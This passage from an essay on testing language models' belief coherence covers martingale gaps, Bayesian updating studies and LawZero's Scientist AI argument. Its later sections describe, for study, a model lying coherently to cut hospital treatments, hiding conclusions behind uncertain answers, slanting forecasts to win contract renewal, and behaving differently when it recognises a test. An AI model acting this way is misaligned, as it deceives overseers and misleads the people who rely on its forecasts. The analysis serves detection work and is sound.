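A mismatch doesn't prove which number is wrong, since several errors together can produce any of these patterns. To narrow down the cause, the tester can also ask the model how likely a positive result is for a patient who isn't infected. The model's overall probability of a positive result should equal 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38. Only the first of the four faults in the table leaves this equation true, so if the equation holds and the gap remains, the tester should check the posterior credences first.

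### How far should the credence have moved?

When the evidence is free text, any particular report has a tiny probability, which makes the products above hard to compare. Log-odds avoid the problem. Dividing the equation for H by the same equation for not-H cancels P(E), and taking logarithms gives

change in log-odds of H = log of [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)].

The right side is the change that the model's own predictions about the evidence require. In the infection example, a positive result should raise the log-odds by 1.39 and a negative one should lower them by the same amount. The faulty predictor's log-odds rise by 1.39 after a positive result but fall by only 0.54 after a negative one, which is 39 percent of the required change.

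Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made this comparison for language models from five families. One of their ten categories is novelists, and the text is written in the voice of someone with a favorite author. They measured three things in separate contexts:

- the prior, which is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is"
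- the likelihood, which is the probability of "social observers" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading"
- the posterior, which is the probability of "Jane Austen" when the text first mentions a preference for social observers

For each pair of authors, the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the expected update, and the change in the ratio of the two authors' probabilities gives the observed update. The full set has 6,460 combinations of category, pair, evidence and preceding conversation. The table shows the largest model listed for each family. The gradient is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones. A perfect Bayesian would have a gradient and correlation both equal to 1.

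| Model family | Parameters, billions | Correlation | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models generally had higher correlations, but every model had a gradient below 0.5, meaning that its credences moved, on average, less than half as far as its own likelihoods required.

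Imran and colleagues found that the gradient was lower for less probable evidence, but they don't know why. Noise in the likelihoods may be part of the explanation. The probability of an exact phrase depends on its style and length as well as its meaning, and random errors in the expected updates would lower the gradient even for a model that updates correctly.

Weak updating of this kind may produce almost no martingale gap. If the infection predictor changed its log-odds by only 40 percent of the required amount after either result, its credence would be 0.427 after a positive and 0.197 after a negative. Those credences average to 0.285, a gap of only −0.015. The outcome check would show differences of −0.078 and +0.062, which nearly cancel.

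The choice of summary statistic also matters. Imran and colleagues first considered averaging the squared difference between expected and observed updates, but a model that gives every word the same probability has an error of zero on that measure, because its expected and observed updates are both always zero. They suspect that a similar problem explains why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, since error measures can penalize models for making more confident predictions. If correlation is used instead, the gradient is needed too, because a model can have a perfect correlation while always moving only a tenth as far as it should.

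These results cover only base models (those without instruction tuning) with at most about 15 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how far current reasoning models fall short of the required updates.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the correlation to games, where a model must infer something hidden from an opponent's moves. The paper calculates it both for the beliefs the model states and for beliefs that a simple linear model reads from inside the network. Comparing the two could show whether a fault is already in the internal estimate or appears only in the stated number. But in one of the games, the likelihoods come from the opponent, another language model. A low correlation could then mean that the player misjudges its opponent, even if the player's own beliefs are consistent.

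### When is a gap justified?

Philosophers have described cases in which a person is right to keep her present credence even though she should expect it to change. In David Christensen's example, which Briggs discusses, a drug makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take the drug expects her credence that she can fly to rise to 0.99, but this gives her no reason to believe it now.

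Another case involves forgetting. A man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget what he had for dinner and will remember only that he eats spaghetti one night in ten. His expected later credence that he had spaghetti is therefore 0.10, but his present credence should be much higher because the plate is in front of him. The example comes from Talbott's *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (1991). Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics of his reflection principle, compares most of their examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. Spohn later generalized the principle by adding a backward-looking version.

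Briggs repairs reflection with a correction term. A person's present credence in H, given that she will later have credence q in H, should be q − D, where D is the amount by which she expects q to exceed the credence that her evidence would then support. In the qualified version described earlier, D is zero.

Briggs illustrates the correction with an example adapted from Maher. A magician named Persi is about to report the result of a fair coin toss. You are 90 percent sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will believe him completely either way. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, but your credence will be 1, so D is 0.05.

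For the predictor that underreacts to negative results, D is zero after a positive result and 0.20 − 0.097 = 0.103 after a negative one. The average of D is 0.62 × 0.103 = 0.064, which equals the martingale gap. A predictor that accounted for this underreaction could therefore expect a later credence of 0.364 and still be right to keep its present credence at 0.30.

When r = s but c differs, the tester can ask, "Suppose that after reading the result you give infection a probability of 0.20. How likely is it that the patient is infected?" An answer of 0.097 means that the model expects its later credence to be mistaken, a case of Briggs's self-doubt. An answer of 0.20 means that its present answers conflict, because a model that trusts its later credences should already give infection a probability of 0.364.

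A good reason to distrust a later credence justifies c, but it doesn't justify the later credence itself. The drugged person is still wrong to think that she can fly, and the predictor is still wrong to stop at 0.20, so a gap of this kind still reflects a fault in the updating.

Some expected changes of mind are reasons to change credence now. In another of Briggs's cases, a scientist at a small university thinks she has strong evidence for a major discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs argues that if she expects to respond correctly to true evidence, she should lower her credence now. Likewise, if a model predicts that future inspection reports will make it less confident about the bridge, it should lower its confidence now.

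### Which exceptions apply to a fixed model?

A model whose weights don't change can't take a drug or forget its training, but it can lose part of its context. Suppose a patient's first infection test is positive, so the model's credence is 0.632. If the software later deletes that result to save space, the credence will return to 0.30. Given advance notice of the deletion, the model can expect a future credence of 0.30 and still be right to answer 0.632 now. In the standard sampling test, the tester puts the full background in both prompts, so memory loss can't justify a gap there.

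Text in the context can impair a model's judgment without any change to its weights. An insistent user who persuades a model without giving evidence has much the same effect as Persi. This exception matters only if the evidence channel includes such text. A one-line laboratory result contains no persuasion, so a large gap there points to ordinary faulty updating.

Briggs also considers changes in a person's standards of evidence, for example after years at a university that teaches students to weigh evidence differently. For a model, the closest equivalent is further training or a change to its standing instructions, neither of which happens during a test of a fixed model.

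Lastly, a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the city hires extra crews whenever the model's forecast that the bridge will reopen on time is below 0.50, and the crews raise the chance of that from 0.30 to 0.80. Any forecast below 0.50 then makes the chance 0.80, while any other forecast leaves it at 0.30. Every number the model could publish is wrong, so a model that has to publish its credence will need to revise it after learning how the city responded.

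If the chance of an event changes more gradually with the published forecast, a correct forecast can exist. For example, if publishing a forecast p makes the chance 0.60 − 0.5p, then publishing 0.40 makes the chance exactly 0.40.

This problem can arise when a fixed model is in use, since people may act on its answers. During a test, nobody acts on c, so the tester only has to make sure that all the prompts describe the same situation. If the prompt for generating evidence states that the city has read a forecast but the prompt for c omits this, the two numbers are estimates for different situations.

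### Which answer is closer to the truth?

The gap alone doesn't show whether to believe c or s. The faulty predictor has the right direct credence, 0.30, and the wrong average, 0.364. A predictor with a direct credence of 0.236 and correct answers to everything else has the same gap, but its average, 0.30, is correct.

Potash's data allow this kind of comparison for averages over listed hidden states. The table covers cases where the direct answer and the average differ by more than 0.5 log-odds. It omits GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had too few such cases. Errors are mean distances from the correct answer, in log-odds.

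| Model | Cases | Average closer to the truth | Error of the direct answer | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 64% | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 38% | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 28% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Replacing direct answers with averages would have helped Gemini and hurt Haiku, so averaging is not a general correction. The evidence that it hurts Haiku is stronger than the evidence that it helps Gemini. If we treat the cases as independent, the 95 percent interval for Gemini's 64 percent runs from about 43 to 82 percent, which includes 50 percent. Haiku's interval runs from about 14 to 47 percent, which is entirely below 50 percent.

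Across all cases, including those with small gaps, the average was closer to the truth only 39 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. It lowered the mean error for three of the seven models, by at most 0.07.

Errors in the parts of an average carry over into the average, and some parts may be less accurate than others. In its incoherent cases, DeepSeek's probabilities for the hidden states had a mean error of 1.06, compared with 0.63 for its answers given each state. A tester with a better source for the weaker part can use it instead. For example, the predictor that gives positive tests a probability of 0.50 has an average of 0.364. If laboratory records show that 38 percent of such tests are positive, replacing 0.50 with 0.38 lowers the average to 0.30. The result is no longer the model's sampled expectation, but it is a better estimate of the chance of infection.

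The component answers can also show that the direct answer is wrong. DeepSeek made one mistake on Potash's causal items, giving a direct answer of 0.67 for the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. Its other answers were all correct when checked against the counts in the prompt, and their average was 0.605, the correct probability.

Without such a check, the best guide is the model's record on similar questions that have been settled. The tester can use whichever of c and s had smaller errors on those questions. If there is no record, the midpoint is a reasonable compromise, because its error is never larger than the average of the two errors. It can still be worse than the better of the two estimates. In Haiku's incoherent cases, the direct answers had a mean error of 0.89 in log-odds, while the midpoint's mean error is only guaranteed to be at most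 1.15.

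## What does passing the check show, and can it rule out hidden goals?

A model can pass the check even if all of its answers, before and after the evidence, are badly wrong.

### Bad predictors that pass

Suppose 30 percent of the patients in the infection example really are infected. The table compares the coherent predictor with three others that also have no martingale gap. The last column gives the Brier score after the test (lower is better).

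| Predictor | Before the test | After a positive | After a negative | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.30 | 0.632 | 0.097 | 0.30 | 0.143 |
| Halves every update | 0.30 | 0.466 | 0.198 | 0.30 | 0.159 |
| Always says 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Moves half as far, in the wrong direction | 0.30 | 0.134 | 0.402 | 0.30 | 0.294 |

The correct changes average to zero, so they still average to zero when all of them are multiplied by the same number, such as a half or minus a half. The predictor in the last row passes the check even though it lowers its probability of an infection when the test is positive, and its forecasts are worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

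Checking each outcome separately, as described earlier, would catch the predictors that halve or reverse their updates. It wouldn't catch a predictor that answers 0.50 to every question, because those answers are consistent with each other and with a world in which the test is uninformative.

A predictor can also be coherent but miscalibrated. Suppose only 10 percent of the patients are infected, but the coherent predictor starts at 0.30. It gives infection a probability of 0.63 after a positive result, but only 31 percent of the patients who test positive are infected. A tester needs real outcomes to discover this miscalibration.

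A pass does exclude one kind of fault, a systematic drift in the model's answers as it reads the evidence it predicts.

### The model's evidence and the world's

A model that passes on its own samples can still drift on real evidence, as the infection predictor did earlier when positive results were more common than it expected. Let p(E) be the model's probability for a piece of evidence and w(E) its real frequency. If the martingale gap is zero, the average change in the model's credence on real evidence is the sum of

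(w(E) − p(E)) × c(E)

over all the possible pieces of evidence. When only 10 percent of patients are infected, 26 percent of tests come out positive, while the predictor expects 38 percent. The sum is −0.12 × 0.632 + 0.12 × 0.097 = −0.064, so its credence falls from 0.30 to 0.236 on average.

Sampling also rarely tests how a model responds to surprises. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the inspectors reporting that the bridge's plans were forged. A run of 200 samples has a 98 percent chance of containing no such report, so the model could respond absurdly to one and still pass. If the model is overconfident, such surprises will occur more often in reality than in its samples.

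Testing with real changes of belief is harder because only one future happens for each claim. *Martingale Score* gets around this by pooling many claims. For each claim, it takes a belief at one point in a model's written reasoning and the change that follows, then fits a straight line:

change in belief = β0 + β1 × starting belief.

The score is the slope, β1. For a coherent reasoner it should be zero, because the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of the change. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

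The experiments used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and from Polymarket, a betting market
- contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
- whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

Each model worked under three conditions: no instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive slope. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.80 rises by about 0.06 more in one step than a belief that starts at 0.20. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference: the average slope was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for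 no instruction. When a model debated a copy of itself on forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

In forecasting, combinations with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores. At a slope of about 0.04, solo forecasts scored worse than always forecasting 50%. The paper didn't establish this link for paper reviews.

Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which could exaggerate entrenchment because a model at that temperature follows its most probable line of argument almost every time. A coherent model with a belief of 0.70 might find a supporting argument in 70 percent of samples at a temperature of 1 but in nearly all samples at 0.1, so its belief would seem to rise predictably. Low temperature can't be the full explanation, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1 and all nine of its solo slopes were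 positive.

The other problem is that GPT-4o supplied the belief scores. It read all the steps of an argument in one prompt and gave its own probability after each step, as an independent observer. If the conclusion influenced its score for the beginning, that alone would produce a positive slope. GPT-4o's scores correlated well with those of other models and two human raters (0.72 to 0.88), but the other model judges could have the same bias.

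A slope of zero wouldn't prove coherence either. A model that raises every belief by 0.05 has a slope of zero, as does one that halves every update.

### Real news

In *Martingale Score*, the evidence is still the model's own writing. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used real news instead. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. A model forecasts with and without the news, and they compare the difference with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They chose the crowd as the standard rather than the final outcome because a good forecaster shouldn't be certain of an unlikely event, even if it later happens.

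They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the models' forecasts moved far too little. The forecasts also often moved in a different direction from the crowd's. When they calculated the direction (up, down or unchanged) from the two forecasts, the best model matched the crowd 35 percent of the time. When they instead asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched 49 percent of the time. The two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often when shown every news item since the question opened instead of only the latest.

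The results show poor agreement with the crowd more clearly than they show under-reaction. The main measure of size squares the difference between the model's change and the crowd's, so it doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd went from 60 to 62 percent, a model had to move a whole point on its scale to match the crowd's direction. A smaller change by the model could also be reasonable, because it saw only one headline while the crowd had access to everything published in the meantime.

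The results of Imran and colleagues are still consistent with under-reaction. The martingale check could miss under-reaction completely, as it does for the predictor that halves every update.

### Why Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals

The hope that a good predictor might also be a safe one is central to Scientist AI. Its Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and conditioning on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero if every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise, but they don't provide a finished algorithm.

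The Predictor can answer directly or average over statements from the Explainer. These statements are latent, meaning that the data doesn't settle whether they are true. For example, if the dataset records that an engineer called a bridge safe, the Explainer must include "the bridge is safe" among the possible reasons for the engineer's claim. For an averaged answer, the Predictor samples whether each proposed statement is true, answers the question given those truth values, and averages over several such samples. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast, intuitive thinking and warn that it may be incoherent. They also expect that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent one consistent distribution. They therefore expect a gap between direct and averaged answers even when the Predictor works as intended.

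Their argument that such a system would have no goals of its own has three parts:

1. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data. It has no stake in what happens after someone reads the answer.
2. Training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what its answers bring about, a condition they call consequence-invariance.
3. Causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and Predictors that make them are rare, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

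LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the second part with a football example. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system.) A player for Brazil who wants to correctly predict a World Cup result could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. A Predictor would have a similar incentive if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release. The developers therefore have to train it on a fixed dataset and can't use its later forecasting record to choose between versions.

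The third part rests on a theorem about dangerous Predictors. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. All possible Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, then the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R.

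To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar argument about Go. If one move in 100 is good, a player who moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

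These numbers are tiny because they assume the errors are independent. A single internal rule, such as "rate a message as safe whenever that serves the goal", could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had such a rule, R could be around one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The Go example shows why C matters so much. Training routinely finds winning strategies that random play would never find, because it rewards winning. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on training not pushing toward dangerous Predictors, even by accident.

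Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. They also remain concerned that the network might contain a goal-pursuing process that gives generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes flatly that the training does not produce a schemer. The press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is more cautious and describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

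Coherence is still not a test for hidden goals. The argument starts from how developers train the Predictor, and coherence would be a by-product of reaching the posterior. A coherent Predictor may not have reached the posterior, because infinitely many sets of probabilities are coherent and only one of them is the posterior.

### Coherent with goals, incoherent without them

In decision theory, an ideal agent has coherent probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Coherence constrains only the probabilities, so a coherent agent could have any utility function. An agent with dangerous goals might also answer every question honestly for now, because honest answers keep it in use.

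A model can even lie coherently. Suppose a model's real credence in infection is 0.30, but it wants the hospital to treat fewer patients and so answers as if the credence were 0.10. It gives these answers:

- infection now: 0.10
- a positive test: 0.26
- infection after a positive test: 0.308
- infection after a negative test: 0.027

The last two average to 0.10, and all four come from one joint distribution, so checking each outcome wouldn't expose the lie either.

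Bengio and colleagues argue that deception is hard to sustain because a false answer has to agree with paraphrases, logical consequences and the rest of the data. This is persuasive when the model's answers can be compared with facts. If the model states 26 percent but its real credence is 38 percent, and that credence is accurate, 38 percent of the tests will come out positive. But a model could limit its lies to questions that nobody can settle yet, where a check that doesn't need correct answers would be most useful.

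A model can also hide a conclusion by giving an uncertain answer. Bengio argues that enough data and computing power would make his system's confident answers trustworthy, but he accepts that its uncertain answers might still hide conclusions it had reached. He therefore proposes that if the system gives an uncertain answer about whether an action is harmful, nobody should take that action.

When forecasts affect events, a predictor can be coherent and accurate and still steer those events. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right, and people's reactions make any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 correct. Suppose it forecasts 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of position 10, and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. The marker will travel from 0 to 10 in about 20 steps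 and then stay nearby. The forecasts are all correct and consistent with each other, but they also determine where the marker goes.

Their formal definition of consequence-invariance excludes this predictor. It requires a predictor to give the same answers if someone swaps future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent, such as left and right in this example. A pull toward 10 would then have to come with an equal pull toward −10. But the definition still allows a steady pull toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and a predictor that always gives the same number. They add that the property is hard to verify from a model's answers alone.

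A model with no goals can still fail the check through ordinary error. The predictor that moves only to 0.20 after a negative test could do that without any motive. Many of the models in Potash's study gave inconsistent answers about invented machines and news sources, and nothing in those results suggests that they were aiming for a particular answer. A failed check is a reason to look for the cause, which is more likely to be misread wording or poor arithmetic than a hidden goal.

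### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has hidden goals. The tester also believes that 90 percent of harmless models would pass the check, and 80 percent of goal-directed ones. All three numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden goals after a pass is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.89 = 0.09.

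Passing the check lowers the probability that a model is goal-directed from 10 percent to 9. In the next table, the pass rate for harmless models stays at 90 percent, while the rate for goal-directed models varies.

| Goal-directed models that pass | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 9% | 18% |
| 8% | 1% | 51% |

For a pass to lower the suspicion to 1 percent, more than nine in ten goal-directed models would have to fail the check, and nothing about coherence suggests that they would. The row for 95 percent is also realistic. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models were more coherent, so if more capable models are also more likely to have goals of their own, a pass could slightly increase the suspicion.

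Ten passes at the 80 percent rate would lower the suspicion to about 3 percent if they were independent. Repeating the check helps less than that because a model that is coherent about blood tests is probably coherent about bridges too, whether or not it has goals.

### Gaps that follow the consequences

Under LawZero's minimal definition, a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs. A tester can look for this influence by changing only the answer's consequences while keeping the claim and the evidence fixed.

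In the bridge example, the tester could write two versions of every prompt that asks for the direct credence. In one, the city is more likely to renew the model's contract if the forecast is low, and in the other, if the forecast is high. The contract has no effect on the repairs, so an honest predictor should give the same answer in both. The table shows invented results for two models, each with a sampled expectation of 0.30 from prompts that don't mention the contract.

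| Model | Direct credence, low forecast favored | Direct credence, high forecast favored | Martingale gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.06 and −0.06 |
| Answers that favor renewal | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.10 and −0.10 |

The first model has a fault that doesn't depend on the contract. The second model's gap changes sign when the tester reverses the incentive. Its average gap over the two versions is zero, so a tester who pooled them would miss the pattern.

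The tester should repeat this with easy and hard claims. Ordinary errors should grow with difficulty and stay about the same when the incentive is reversed. A gap that depends on the incentive even for easy claims is much harder to explain as a mistake. The tester should also compare the direct credences themselves, because if mentioning the contract pushes the model's credences in the same direction before and after it sees the evidence, there could be no gap in either version.

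Even a clear positive result wouldn't prove that a model has a lasting hidden goal. The model might be imitating people who slant their forecasts to keep a contract, or treating the city's preference as evidence about the bridge. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goal, since it may have one unrelated to contracts. A model might also recognize a test and answer differently than it would in real use. None of the coherence studies described so far varied the consequences of an answer in this way.

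### Training on the check

Developers can train a model to close the gap, as Kim and colleagues did with their self-consistency loss. Passing the check after such training is weaker evidence about anything other than the gap. Suppose 99 percent of harmless models and 99 percent of goal-directed ones pass after this training. If an evaluator thought a model had a 10 percent chance of being goal-directed, a pass wouldn't change that estimate. Training could also turn the model into a bad predictor that still passes.

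On the other hand, such training may produce a better predictor, because developers can correct the gap even on questions without known answers. But as with ArbitrageForecaster, greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. *Martingale Score* proposes testing this directly by training a model to reduce its slope and checking whether its Brier score also improves.

It also matters which answer the training changes. If a model's belief about cracks in the bridge today conflicts with its forecast of the reopening, training could remove the conflict by changing either one. Bengio and colleagues suggest a design in which the model learns explanations from past data, and training on predictions about the future can't alter those explanations. Training would then have to change the forecast to fit the belief about the cracks. Without this restriction, a preference about the future could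 distort what the model believes about the present.

Developers who train on the check should therefore keep other tests out of training. Settled questions can show whether the model has become more accurate, and prompts with reversed incentives can show whether its answers depend on their consequences. Training on those prompts too would weaken them as evidence in the same way.
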